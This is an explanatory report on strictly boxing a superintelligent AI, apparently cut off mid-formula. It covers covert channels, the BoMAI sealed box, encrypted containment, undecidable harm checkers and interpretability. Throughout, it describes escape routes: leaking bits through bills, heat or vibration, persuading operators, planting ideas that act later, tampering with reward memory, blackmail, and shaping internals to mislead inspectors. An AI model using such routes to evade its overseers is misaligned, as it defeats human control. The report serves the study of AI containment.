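# Strict boxing of a superintelligent AI and the ban on its asking about humans

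## What is an AI box, and what counts as a query?

An AI box is a physical or virtual enclosure for running an artificial intelligence so that nothing passes between it and the outside world except through channels its operators chose. The idea belongs to AI safety, the study of how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm, and mostly comes up in discussions of superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Brundage (2015), a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, defines superintelligence in almost the same way. The strictest kind of box has no network and no physical channel that its builders did not intend. Nobody inspects the machine's internals, and the machine may not ask questions of its own. Such a box is usually pictured as a Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that blocks many electromagnetic fields.

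Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, use "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" to mean the same thing. Writers differ slightly on what the box restricts. For Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, boxing essentially means restricting the machine's means of influencing the world. In Bostrom's classification, tabulated in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), boxing limits sensors as well as actuators, so it also restricts what information gets in. The wider sense is useful here because a ban on asking questions limits what the machine can find out.

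A channel is any path by which a state on one side of the wall can affect the other. A text terminal is a channel, and so is a fan whose pitch changes with the processor's load, if anyone or anything outside can hear it. Engineers measure a channel's capacity in bits. A message picked from *N* possible messages carries at most log₂ *N* bits, so a yes-or-no reply carries at most one. Armstrong suggests limiting a boxed machine to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which comes to about 1.6 bits per reply. Letting it give a probability to three significant figures raises that to roughly ten bits.

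### Why run a system nobody trusts?

An untrusted system is one whose goals are unknown, so its operators must assume it works against them. Babcock and colleagues argue that such a system still has to be switched on, because someone has to test it. They start from the thesis that an advanced AI with almost any goal will develop certain subgoals, such as preserving itself and acquiring resources, and infer that an unsafe system would have a motive to falsify its own tests. Developers hope to build systems that learn what people value, or that at least do not resist correction. A system with both properties would not need a box, but experience with software suggests that developers are very unlikely to get this right the first time, and the box is there for the attempts that go wrong. Babcock and colleagues regard containment as a tool for testing and development only, and cite the writer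 Vernor Vinge's judgment that confinement is "intrinsically impractical" in the long run.

Armstrong's case rests more on what a boxed system could be used for. He discusses the oracle, which *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, defines as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. Armstrong points out that libertarians, communists and utilitarians would each want a free-acting AI to have different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in the box and answers accurately. This makes a safe oracle much easier to specify than a safe free agent, but not easy to build, and Armstrong does not claim otherwise. He adds, more modestly, that a well-designed physical box would leave manipulating the people outside as the only way to escape, and that closing off all the other ways still has some value.

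Suppose a laboratory wants a new alloy for aircraft engine bolts, one that keeps its strength at 700 °C in salty air, and asks a boxed system to design it. The recipe is a short message, and the laboratory can cast a sample and test it. This looks close to the ideal use of a box, but it isn't perfectly safe, because a hostile AI could supply an alloy that passes every test and fails after ten years in service.

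Arbital's *Boxed AI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, identifies this trade-off as the central difficulty. Operators need a channel that the AI cannot use to manipulate them but that still carries information important enough to change larger events. It seems possible, for instance, to learn reliably from a boxed AI that a theorem humans specified beforehand has a proof in standard set theory, but nobody knows how to save the world with that information. A bolt alloy is more useful than a proof certificate, but also harder to make safe, because people will have to build something with it.

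### Lampson's confinement problem

In 1973 Butler Lampson published a brief note on a version of this problem, which he called the confinement problem. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) restates it in terms of a customer program, a service program and the service's owner. Suppose the service calculates taxes. It needs the customer's confidential figures to do its work, and the owner needs a copy of the bill to collect payment, but the owner must not receive the figures. The problem is whether anyone can guarantee this while keeping the service fully usable.

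Forbidding the service to contact its owner is not enough, because the bill must still reach the owner. If the service program writes the bill, it can hide customer data in the exact amount. Suppose bills come to about forty dollars and no customer questions the cents. The cents can take a hundred values, so each bill can leak up to 6.6 bits unnoticed. Eight bills would be enough to leak a nine-digit identity number and a six-figure salary to the nearest dollar.

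Computer scientists call such a path a covert channel. To guarantee confinement, the designers must find and remove every covert channel. Sometimes they can remove one without making the system less useful. In this example, the customer could write the bill, and the owner could only accept or reject it. When designers cannot remove a channel, Lampson advised reducing its capacity as far as they can while keeping the system useful. He suspected that confinement might routinely be impossible to guarantee in even moderately complex systems.

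An AI box replaces the service with a much more capable program. The alloy recipe then corresponds to the bill, as the one message that must go out for the arrangement to be useful. The two cases differ in one way that matters for queries. Lampson's service already holds the secrets, so the only danger is in what leaves. A boxed superintelligence may start out knowing little about the people around it, so its operators also have a reason to watch what enters. Babcock and colleagues recognise this when they identify a class of information that developers should keep from the AI.

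The debate about AI boxes goes back at least to 2002. In March and July that year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played two games over private text chat in which he acted as a boxed AI and a volunteer acted as the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky would pay ten dollars in the first game and twenty in the second if he failed to talk his way out (by Armstrong's count he got out in three of five such games). In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described the ideal of a "leakproof" simulated world for trying out AI systems. In 2012 Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed ways to control an oracle, and judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, recast Chalmers's ideal as the "AI confinement problem" and proposed a protocol for a more secure enclosure. In 2017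 Babcock and colleagues, including Yampolskiy, treated containment more as an engineering problem. They divided it into seven subproblems, including the threat model and human factors, and proposed grading containment as light, medium or heavy.

### What crosses the wall

Even a strict box must let some things through its wall, or the AI inside would be useless. Four kinds of thing can cross, and they differ in direction and in who decides what they contain.

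| What crosses | Direction | Who chooses the content | In the alloy laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied data | In | The humans | A handbook of metal properties |
| Operator question | In | The humans | "Which alloy stays strong at 700 °C in salty air?" |
| Answer | Out | The system, in a format the humans set | A recipe in percentages by weight |
| Query and its reply | Out, then in | The system chooses the request, and so the topic of the reply | "How strong is sample 14 after an hour at 700 °C?", then the measurement |

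A machine that cannot make queries still learns something about people whenever its operators ask it a question. The question about salty air suggests that the people outside fly aircraft near the sea and do not yet have the metal they want. Armstrong thinks operators cannot tell how much they reveal, because a superintelligence would infer more from their questions than they could. These would be errors, he writes, "we couldn't even know we had committed". He therefore thinks restrictions on input are likely to be less useful than restrictions on output.

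A query is a request in which the system itself chooses what information to ask for. Machine learning researchers call a learner that picks its own data an active learner, and one that takes whatever data it gets a passive learner. A system given a metal handbook can read only what the editors thought worth printing, but with a query it can ask for the specific fact it lacks.

A query is also an output, even though its purpose is to get information. Yudkowsky's suggested rules for the box game include an example in which a gatekeeper grants "input-only access" to an internet connection that can send arbitrary HTTP GET commands, the messages a browser uses to request a page. This access also lets the AI send information out, because it composes each request and can put whatever it chooses in the address. Yudkowsky lists this among the scenarios that a real AI could obviously use to get loose,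 but it does not count as a win in the game, where the gatekeeper has to let the AI out voluntarily.

Two borderline cases help clarify the definition. If the operators copy the handbook into the box before they start the machine, the handbook is supplied data, and the system can look up any page without sending anything outside. If the handbook sits on a server outside the box, every lookup is a query, because whoever or whatever runs the server receives a message that the system composed. The other case concerns the system's answers. A recipe that ends with "Would you accept a bolt five per cent heavier?" contains a query, whatever the operators call it. But if the system offers a light recipe and a heavy one, and later learns which one the laboratory cast, it has found out a preference without asking, and a ban on queries does not cover that.

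### Three sorts of query

Discussions of an AI "asking humans" tend to confuse three things. A query *about* humans has people as its subject. The alloy system has good reason to ask "How hard do fitters tighten a bolt by hand?", since the bolt must withstand that force. A query *answered by* humans can be on any subject. The system might ask the laboratory's metallurgist, "Have you seen this mix of nickel and chromium crack as it cools?" The question is about metal, but the reply reflects the metallurgist's choice of words, typing speed and occasional mistakes. An instrument or a database can also answer a query. For example, the system might send "Pull sample 14 until it breaks and report the force" to a testing machine, which returns a number.

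A query can carry more than one of these labels, because "about humans" describes its subject while the other two describe who or what answers it. The system could learn about fitters by asking a fitter or, without involving anyone, by searching maintenance records for bolts that failed from overtightening. The wording of a ban therefore matters. A ban on queries about humans stops the search of the maintenance records but allows the conversation with the metallurgist, while a ban on queries answered by humans does the opposite. Neither ban stops the test of sample 14, which is probably harmless as long as no technician has to mount the sample by hand. If one does, replies will come late at weekends, and the system will learn something about people from the delay.

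This report examines the claim that a box strict enough for an untrusted superintelligence must forbid it to originate queries about humans. This restriction is weaker than the full strict box, which rules out every query, including the one about sample 14. Operators could still ask the system questions about people and load data about people into it. The claim is therefore interesting only if a hostile system gains something by choosing the questions itself, beyond what it could work out from the material its operators give it.

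## What would a sealed box have to block?

A Faraday cage works because electrons can move freely in metal. An outside electric field pushes these electrons until their own field almost cancels it inside the cage. Michael Faraday showed this in 1836 by lining a room with metal foil and letting a high-voltage generator discharge against the outside. His electroscope, an instrument that detects electric charge, registered none on the inner walls.

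Metal also weakens radio waves, in both directions. A rapidly changing field dies out as it enters a conductor, falling to about 37 per cent of its surface strength over a distance called the skin depth. For copper and a field that oscillates a million times a second, the skin depth is 0.066 millimetres, so a sheet one millimetre thick, or about fifteen skin depths, weakens the field several million times. At one oscillation a second the skin depth is 6.6 centimetres, and the same sheet makes hardly any difference. A steady magnetic field passes through, which is why a compass still works inside a Faraday cage. Builders can add a magnetic alloy that draws slowly changing fields aside, but this only weakens them.

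The size of any holes in the box also matters. A mesh stops waves much longer than its holes are wide and lets shorter ones through. The mesh in a microwave oven door blocks waves about twelve centimetres long but lets through visible light, which has a wavelength below a thousandth of a millimetre, so the cook can see the food.

Even a perfect cage would leave several other channels open. Sound travels through metal as vibration. Anyone who can measure the current in the power cable can tell how hard the machine is working. People who go in and out can carry information on a disk, in notes or in their memory.

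Heat is especially hard to block, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. If builders sealed a one-kilowatt machine in with ten tonnes of concrete and let no heat escape, the concrete would warm by about ten degrees a day. A computer that runs for months must therefore release heat through the wall, and the flow can vary with what the machine is doing. Builders can make the flow less informative, for instance by running a heater whenever the processor is idle to keep the total constant.

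### Why a slow leak matters

One bit a second is very slow for a computer network, but it adds up to 86,400 bits a day. At eight bits per character, that is 10,800 characters of plain text, or roughly 1,800 words, and compression would fit in more. A 256-bit encryption key would get out in four minutes and sixteen seconds. Even one bit a minute adds up to about thirty words a day.

These figures are more worrying when compared with the channel the operators mean to leave open. An operator who accepts a hundred of Armstrong's three-way replies a day has approved about 160 bits. A leak of one bit a second would carry more than five hundred times as much a day, and the operator might spend all his effort checking the approved replies.

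Information can also leak into the box. Thirty-three bits are enough to identify one person among the roughly eight billion alive, and a channel carrying one bit per second would deliver them in about half a minute.

An outward leak does no harm unless something outside responds to it. The owner of Lampson's tax service was waiting for the leak, whereas a boxed AI may have no accomplice at first. But the operators cannot easily rule out a receiver, which might be another computer or a person who does not know that the pattern he reacts to came from the box. A cautious designer therefore tries to limit what leaves the box even if no one seems to be listening.

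### The walls of the BoMAI box

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) introduced a theoretical system called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) extends BoMAI and gives the most detailed published plan for a sealed box. BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns to choose actions that bring it high reward. Its actions are short texts shown on a screen. A human operator types text in reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1. Nobody could run BoMAI as specified, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives to it. But the box uses mostly familiar engineering, and Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford it.

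Unusually, the plan puts the operator inside the containment, in a glass box. Around the glass are a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and another concrete box with a Faraday cage around it. Airtight doors lead through each layer. The computer is in the inner wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see its screen through the glass but cannot take it apart. He types by reaching up to block laser beams that shine through the glass. Another beam is the exit button. Blocking it ends the episode, fills the vacuum layers with air and unlocks the doors.

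Pressure sensors monitor both vacuums. If the pressure rises in either, the system erases the computer's memory and explosives destroy the whole structure, with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues think the operator's occupational risk is much smaller than a coal miner's or an astronaut's.

The operator is inside because the plan treats him as a possible messenger. A person who has read a superintelligence's texts may want to do what it asks, so the walls must hold against him as well. Cohen and colleagues argue that they can, on three assumptions:

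1. Information can cross space only in matter waves (such as sound), packets of matter, light or gravitational waves.
2. The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction with only his body and clothes.
3. The operator cannot control his emission of any massive particles that pass through glass.

The argument is that builders could limit the operator to sending *X* bits outside during an episode, where they choose *X*. Matter waves are the hardest to block, because at least one solid support must run through the vacuum layers to hold up the glass box, unless the whole apparatus is in orbit. The operator could tap on the support or send heat through it. But his body holds a limited amount of energy, which rules out signals at very high frequencies, and very low frequencies are too slow to carry much information before the episode's time limit. The builders then have to block only the frequencies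 in between. To do this, they make one part of the support damp vibrations and another add enough random noise to mask any remaining signal.

The standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel shows why this can work. A channel with a bandwidth of *B* cycles per second, signal power *S* and noise power *N* carries at most

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits per second.

Suppose the band is 1,000 cycles per second wide and the noise is a million times stronger than the signal. Then *C* is about 0.0014 bits per second, and an hour-long episode can leak about five bits. The builders can lower the figure by adding noise or damping, but they can never reach zero, which is why the plan's guarantee is for *X* bits. Cohen and colleagues call the damping an interesting engineering problem and sketch one approach without working it out rigorously. Equipment would detect the wave at one point of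 the support and cancel it further along.

The analysis also covers more exotic carriers of information. Neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, could in theory reveal where the operator is standing, because he blocks slightly more of them than air does, but a typical person blocks only one every few years. A layer of lead would block muons, and the gravitational waves from a moving body are far too weak to detect.

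The bound mainly covers what the operator can send, but the computer is likely to be the stronger transmitter. A resting human body gives off about a hundred watts, while a large AI system can use many thousands of times that, and its currents produce slowly changing magnetic fields that a Faraday cage blocks poorly. The outer vacuum and the cage also surround the computer, so the same method of damping and noise might apply, but someone would have to recalculate the bound for much more energy.

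### Could a superintelligence know a channel that we do not?

Cohen and colleagues base their case for the walls on physics rather than on outsmarting the machine. A less intelligent guard has no hope of guessing which trick a superintelligence will try. But no amount of intelligence makes a physically impossible action possible, so the guard does not have to guess whether the machine will find a way to do it. Cohen and colleagues therefore list the carriers that any of the operator's tricks would have to use, rather than the tricks themselves, and try to limit each carrier.

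Critics have objected that people can prove an action impossible only according to some theory of physics, and a superintelligence may have a better theory. The gap between our theory and the truth almost never matters to engineers, but it could matter if the AI understands physics better than the people who built its box. An unknown channel could be dangerous even without a human listener, since it might move matter or feed into a channel that people do monitor.

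Cohen answers by treating the assumption as a matter of probability. He thinks it very unlikely that a human or a computer, cut off from everything else and with a limited supply of energy, could send information by a carrier physicists have never noticed. A proof that depends on a very probable assumption is still worth having. This seems reasonable, at least for new forces of nature. Physicists have long tested ordinary matter at everyday energies, and would have had many chances to notice a force strong enough for a computer to signal with.

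The more likely failure is that people overlook something in known physics. The published list of carriers seems to leave out two effects, or at best covers them loosely. One is a slowly changing magnetic field, which is not light in the usual sense. The other is the ordinary gravitational pull of the operator's body on nearby objects, which changes slightly when he walks across the room, without any need for gravitational waves. Both effects are weak, and the builders could probably mask them with noise too. But security researchers have repeatedly found channels in everyday hardware that its designers had not thought of, and a superintelligence would presumably find more.

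A builder who accepts both points would still want the walls because they remove many channels, but would be unwise to treat *X* as a guarantee.

### What happens when the door opens

The walls hold only until the operator leaves with everything he remembers reading, which will usually be far more than *X* bits. Cohen and colleagues know this. They intend the walls to ensure that nothing the system does can affect the outside world until its episode is over. If the system cares only about reward in the current episode, it then has no motive to affect the outside world.

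BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward for the current episode. It cannot influence anything outside the room until the operator leaves, which ends the episode. By then it has received all the reward it will get for that episode, so no change in the outside world can increase that reward. An early exit can only reduce it. If the operator opens the door after twelve steps of a twenty-step episode, the last eight steps each give a reward of 0.

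In the alloy laboratory, this would remove one of the worst possibilities, because a system that cares only about today's episode gains nothing from a bolt that fails in ten years. The laboratory could still receive a bad alloy, since the system gains from any recipe that convinces the operator, right or wrong. Cohen and colleagues think people can fix this kind of mistake by trial and error. For example, the operator could use the next episode to ask for the best argument that the alloy will fail.

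They also consider blackmail, in which the system threatens to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They answer that the system can act outside only through the operator, whether or not he realizes it. He could defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves, so the system would struggle to make it credible.

Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in their own argument. A computer stores rewards in memory, and memory can change. An advanced system might consider tricking the operator into starting a process, after he leaves, that alters the stored reward for the episode just finished. Whether this seems worthwhile to the system depends on whether it believes its reward is what the operator gave or what the memory cell ends up containing. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit all its experience equally well.

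To favour the first belief, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI give less weight to a model of the world for each unit of memory the model uses to compute what happens during an episode. If the penalty is a factor of ten per unit, a model that needs ten extra units starts out ten billion times less likely. Memory used between episodes is not penalised, so a model can reduce its penalty by representing the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and computing the changes afterwards. A system that believes the outside world is frozen has no reason to try to influence it.

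The formal result is that, as the penalty becomes more severe, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches one. This assumes that a sufficiently accurate harmful model always needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the true situation. Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence from ten simple simulated control tasks, in which the smallest successful neural networks tended to be wider when the task had more variables. The task with two variables needed a layer of 20 units, while the two tasks with 24 variables needed 400 and 1,600. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from comparing different tasks, whereas the assumption is about modeling one room with and without the world around it. Cohen and colleagues say a closer test is the next step and do not claim to have settled the matter.

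The word "eventually" is a further weakness, because the theorem gives no bound on how long BoMAI might hold dangerous beliefs first. Cohen and colleagues expect this stage to be fairly safe. They think BoMAI would soon learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there.

In the earlier paper, Cohen and colleagues write that BoMAI would stick to its task "even if it became omniscient". This follows if the rest of the argument holds, because learning more would only confirm to BoMAI that it gains nothing by acting on the outside world. But it follows only for a system whose goal the builders know. If an untrusted system wants something that lies beyond the end of the episode, it has good reason to plant an idea in the operator's mind that will take effect after he leaves. The incentive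 argument doesn't apply to such a system, so the only safeguard left is the physical box, which opens at the end of each episode.

Nothing in BoMAI's design limits questions, which is another departure from the strict box. It can send the operator any text, so it can ask him anything. In some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses the actions in its place, and BoMAI is more likely to call on the mentor the more it expects to learn about the world and about how the mentor behaves. This is harmless if the incentive argument works, but it would let an untrusted system study a person when it expected to learn the most.

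### Encryption as a wall

Homomorphic encryption offers a mathematical barrier instead of a physical one. It scrambles data so that a computer can calculate with it without the key. The answer is also scrambled, and only someone who has the key can read it.

A toy cipher shows how this is possible. It encrypts a number by raising it to the third power, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder, which turns 3 into 27 and 5 into 26. A computer without access to the original numbers can multiply 27 by 26 to get 702, then divide by 33 and keep the remainder, 9. The key holder decrypts the result by raising 9 to the seventh power and again keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. This gives 15, which is 3 times 5. Anyone could break a cipher this small, and it handles only multiplication. Since 2009, cryptographers have had schemes that handle both addition and multiplication, which are enough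 in principle for a computer to run any program on encrypted data.

The idea of encrypting a hostile AI goes back at least to December 2010, when Paul Christiano published *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, an essay that *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) cites. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes how this would work. The operators encrypt the AI itself, so its predictions and actions also come out encrypted, and a human with the secret key decides whether and when to decrypt them. According to the review, Andrew Trask showed in 2017 how to train neural networks in encrypted form.

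Encryption could block many of the channels that a Faraday cage does not. The computer's noise, heat and power draw depend on the numbers it processes, and those numbers are all encrypted. If the cipher is secure, a spy who recorded every vibration of the machine would learn nothing about the AI's thoughts, and the AI could not shape the vibrations into a message that anyone without the key could read. The operators would not have to find each physical channel. Encryption also keeps them from accidentally reading the system's internals, which is itself a channel.

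The arrangement has drawbacks. Calculating with encrypted numbers is far slower than ordinary calculation, and the slowdown would be severe for a very large system. The key and the computer that decrypts the answers still need ordinary physical protection. The security also depends on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard but have not proved to be hard. A superintelligence might therefore defeat the encryption with unknown mathematics, much as it might defeat other barriers with unknown physics, and it would not need a laboratory to work out the mathematics.

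Encryption also leaves the intended channel unchanged. Once the key holder decrypts an answer, he reads the same words he would have read on an unencrypted screen. If the answer contains a question and he encrypts a reply, the system can use that reply as well as it could without encryption.

### Chalmers's leakproof world

Chalmers started instead with the surroundings that an AI should have. Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, reports the four rules that Chalmers gave in a talk in New York that October. People should create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills", allow no external input, and go slow. In the film *The Matrix*, a red pill lets a character leave the simulation he has been living in. Chalmers's phrase "leakproof singularity" refers to the rapid growth of machine intelligence that might follow once machines can design better machines.

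In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) proposes that designers choose the laws of the simulated world so that no action within it can cause a leak. The AI can act freely there while people watch from outside and decide whether it is safe to give it access to the real world. Chalmers suggests a version in which the simulated world has a simple physics and the AI's mind runs as a separate process. An AI that examined its simulated body would find no brain and would probably conclude that mind and body are distinct substances. This setup would make it harder for the AI to reach and improve its own code. To go slowly, designers could build the first systems with a strong dislike of creating successors, or slow the simulation while people study what it has produced.

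He judges a truly leakproof system to be "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI is useful or interesting only if it has some effect on people, who must at least observe it. As soon as they do, information has left the simulation and begun to affect the world outside.

Chalmers's point would hold even if the concrete and copper were perfect, because people open the channel on purpose. Later writers sometimes confuse it with the claim that walls fail. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes his verdict in support of the view that nobody can keep an AI confined. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) stays closer to his point. It defines a contained machine as one whose workings and outputs never leak classified information, and notes that complete imprisonment in a virtual world makes all information about the real world classified. A completely contained machine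 therefore can't help with any real-world problem.

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* argues from the theory of computation that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether running it would harm people. Suppose such a checker existed. Take any program *T*, and write a new one that runs *T* and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when *T* finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in all cases. As *On Controllability of AI* points out, the proof rules out only a checker that works for every program, so people might still be able to check a particular system. The proof also has little bearing on physical walls, which do not have to predict what the program inside will do.

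Chalmers thinks even a rough approximation to the ideal would probably fail to contain a superintelligence. If it can communicate with people and wants to leave, it will find a way to persuade them. If it cannot communicate but has access to human texts, it can work out much of our psychology from them and then behave in ways that lead its observers to let it out. Even without texts, it may be able to learn something about the simulated world's designers from the choices they made. He is more hopeful about earlier and weaker systems. For those, a simulated world is almost certainly safer than a physical body, and it may give people an initial period to study the AI without handing it any control.

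Chalmers cares at least as much about what gets in as about what gets out. Wood quotes him as saying that the key is "preventing information from leaking in". In the published paper, Chalmers softens the rule slightly, from "no external input" to "minimize input", perhaps because he accepts that some information about the designers is unavoidable.

Accidental leaks into the box may be easier to block than leaks out of it. *Side-channels*, a short online essay, argues that physics makes outward leaks very hard to stop, because everything that happens in a computer tends to spread information in all directions. Inward leaks are different if the computer runs the AI as a pure mathematical function, whose result depends only on its inputs. The program then has no clock, network or source of randomness. If the hardware computes the function correctly, the result is the same in Oslo as on the Moon,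 so nothing in the program can depend on where it runs.

Readers of the essay disputed how closely real hardware can match this. Processors have bugs, cosmic rays sometimes flip a bit in memory, and details of how a machine rounds numbers may hint at how people built it. Any overlooked irregularity might let the program measure time and so learn about the machine it runs on. The essay's author replied that large computing clusters suffer between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours, and that training the language model GPT-3 took about one to three million device-hours. That works out to at most about 0.06 expected faults over the whole training run, and a random fault would reveal almost nothing about life on Earth. The author concedes that such strict control does not happen by default, especially when thousands of processors work in parallel, but considers it well within the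 reach of a laboratory that made the effort.

If this is right, a carefully built box can stop almost all information from getting in by accident, even though it cannot close every route out. Nearly everything the system then learns about the world comes from its initial design, the data and questions people choose to give it, or the replies to its own questions.

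## Why would a strict box rule out inspecting the code?

A strict box forbids looking inside the machine, even though this seems safer than talking to it because the machine gets no chance to reply. What inspectors read there changes what they believe and then what they do. In the alloy laboratory, for example, they might send the recipe to the foundry or hold it back. Inspection is therefore useful only if a state inside the box can make a difference outside it, and any path that allows this is a channel.

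Training adjusts a learning system's internal numbers in response to how the system behaves, and once the system is running, its computation determines what is in its memory. Inspectors therefore read material that the system has partly produced, which makes inspection an output channel that the system partly controls. A hostile system that foresaw an inspection might shape its internals to mislead or influence the people who read them.

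The channel can also carry a lot of information. Five thousand words of printout come to about 240,000 bits at eight bits per character. An operator who accepts a hundred of Armstrong's three-way replies a day would take about four years to accept that many bits.

In a reply to commentaries on his paper, Chalmers imagines superintelligent beings who run millions of simulated universes unattended and collect statistics at the end. He thinks the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that someone observes, so the beings may be able to keep unattended ones from posing much danger to them. The statistics would still be a channel, though probably a much narrower one.

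### Four things to inspect

"Inspecting the code" can mean looking at any of four things, and the argument is much stronger for some than for others.

| What people inspect | What produced it | How far the system can shape it |
|---|---|---|
| Code written before the run | Human programmers | Not at all |
| Learned parameters | Training, in response to the system's behaviour | Indirectly |
| Record of the running computation | The system at work | Directly |
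| One-bit verdict | An automatic checker | By at most one bit per check |

The argument is weakest for code that humans wrote before the run. The system did not exist yet, so it cannot have put anything there (unless an earlier AI helped write the code). The laboratory could read every line before switching the machine on, but this code reveals little about a learned system. For a neural network, it mostly specifies how to multiply numbers and how training should adjust them. The same code might produce a system that plays chess or one that designs alloys, depending on the training data.

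A network's parameters contain what it has learned. A hundred billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up 1.6 trillion bits, so people need software tools to make any sense of them. The system can influence its parameters only indirectly, through its behaviour in training, and people chose the rule that turns that behaviour into adjustments. Inspectors can also work on a frozen copy, which cannot react to them.

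The argument is strongest for a record of the running computation. Its contents depend on what the system is doing at the time, which may include working out who will read the record. Even current language models have some control over their internal activity. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a technique that translates this activity into words. They told Claude, a model made by Anthropic, to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but its internal activity translated as "orange" and "fruits". It was poor at suppressing a concept, though a more capable system might do better. When the researchers told it not to think about each of 40 concepts, the concept still appeared among the top five words in nearly every trial.

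The narrowest channel is a program that examines the system and returns only "pass" or "fail", which is one bit. A thousand checks could still carry a thousand bits, and a single bit can matter a great deal if the operators release the system on a "pass". They would also need good reason to trust the program. Encryption could keep them from seeing anything but the verdict, but it would not make the verdict correct.

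### Can a checker recognise every harmful program?

No checker can be right about every program. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* that a perfect harm checker would also solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for any program and input, whether the program ever stops. Turing proved that no program can do this. If a program *H* could, someone could write a program *Q* that takes the text of any program *P* and uses *H* to find out whether *P* stops when given its own text. If *P* stops, *Q* runs forever, and if *P* runs forever, *Q* stops. When given its own text, *Q* would therefore stop exactly if it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so *H* cannot exist.

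For example, a program could test the even numbers from 4 upward and do harm if it ever finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. A perfect checker would have to know whether such a number exists, which mathematicians have been trying to determine since 1742.

Henry Rice's 1953 theorem extends the result to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses this framework to define an alignment property as a set of acceptable behaviours. Rice's theorem rules out a universal verifier that could decide, for any program, whether its behaviour belongs to the set. The theorem covers only what a program does when it runs, but a checker can easily tell whether the program's text contains a particular instruction.

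These results do not prevent people from proving things about a particular program, especially one built to be checked. Yampolskiy doubts that anyone can fully control advanced AI, but he accepts in *On Controllability of AI* that people can verify a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses from its source code. Each of the game's nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks, so there are at most 19,683 boards, and a checker could go through them all.

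*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) makes a similar reply to the impossibility results. It recommends that developers build systems from the set they can prove aligned, and design them to always halt. It claims that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, though it concedes that halting does not make a system aligned. The claim about decidability is too strong unless inputs are limited. A checker can run a halting program on one input and examine the output, but a single bad output on any input makes the program unsafe, and the checker cannot try infinitely many inputs. A box could limit questions to 100 characters from an alphabet of 30, but that still allows more than 10¹⁴⁷ questions, too many to test one by one, so the checker would need a proof that covers them all.

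A checker can also avoid the theorem by leaving some programs undecided. It could pass a program only when given a proof that the program is safe, and return "not proved" for everything else. It would reject many harmless programs, but a cautious laboratory could accept that.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard such problems are with "busy beavers". A busy beaver is a simple program that starts with a blank tape and writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before it stops. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size. In 2021 the record among programs with five internal states was 4,098 symbols, written in 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had settled the behaviour of about forty others. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and proved that the record could not be beaten. People had solved one case of an undecidable problem, but the proof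 came 35 years after the record holder was discovered, and that program was tiny compared with a neural network.

Engineers use formal proofs in safety-critical software such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this approach can extend to a superintelligence, partly because they expect it to have powerful sensors and to take the state of the world as its input. This reason is weaker for a strict box because the box removes the sensors and restricts the input.

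A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how to define harm precisely enough for a checker. Proving an alloy recipe harmless would require a correct theory of how the metal ages and what people will build with it. Proofs about a boxed system are more likely to cover narrow properties, such as whether the percentages in every recipe add up to 100. Such proofs are useful, but they don't show what the system is trying to do.

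### What can inspectors read today?

A ban on inspection rules out what may be the best evidence about whether the system can be trusted. It is hard to distinguish a trustworthy system from one that behaves well because it has recognised the test by looking at behaviour alone. Interpretability researchers try to tell the two apart by studying what a network's internals represent.

The technique that Gurnee and colleagues used is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A language model works on text in small units called tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At each position in the text it holds a long list of numbers, which it updates through a series of layers. The lens estimates how a small change to the list at one layer would affect the words the model is likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer *ℓ* the researchers calculate

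*J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>*ℓ*, *t*</sub>,

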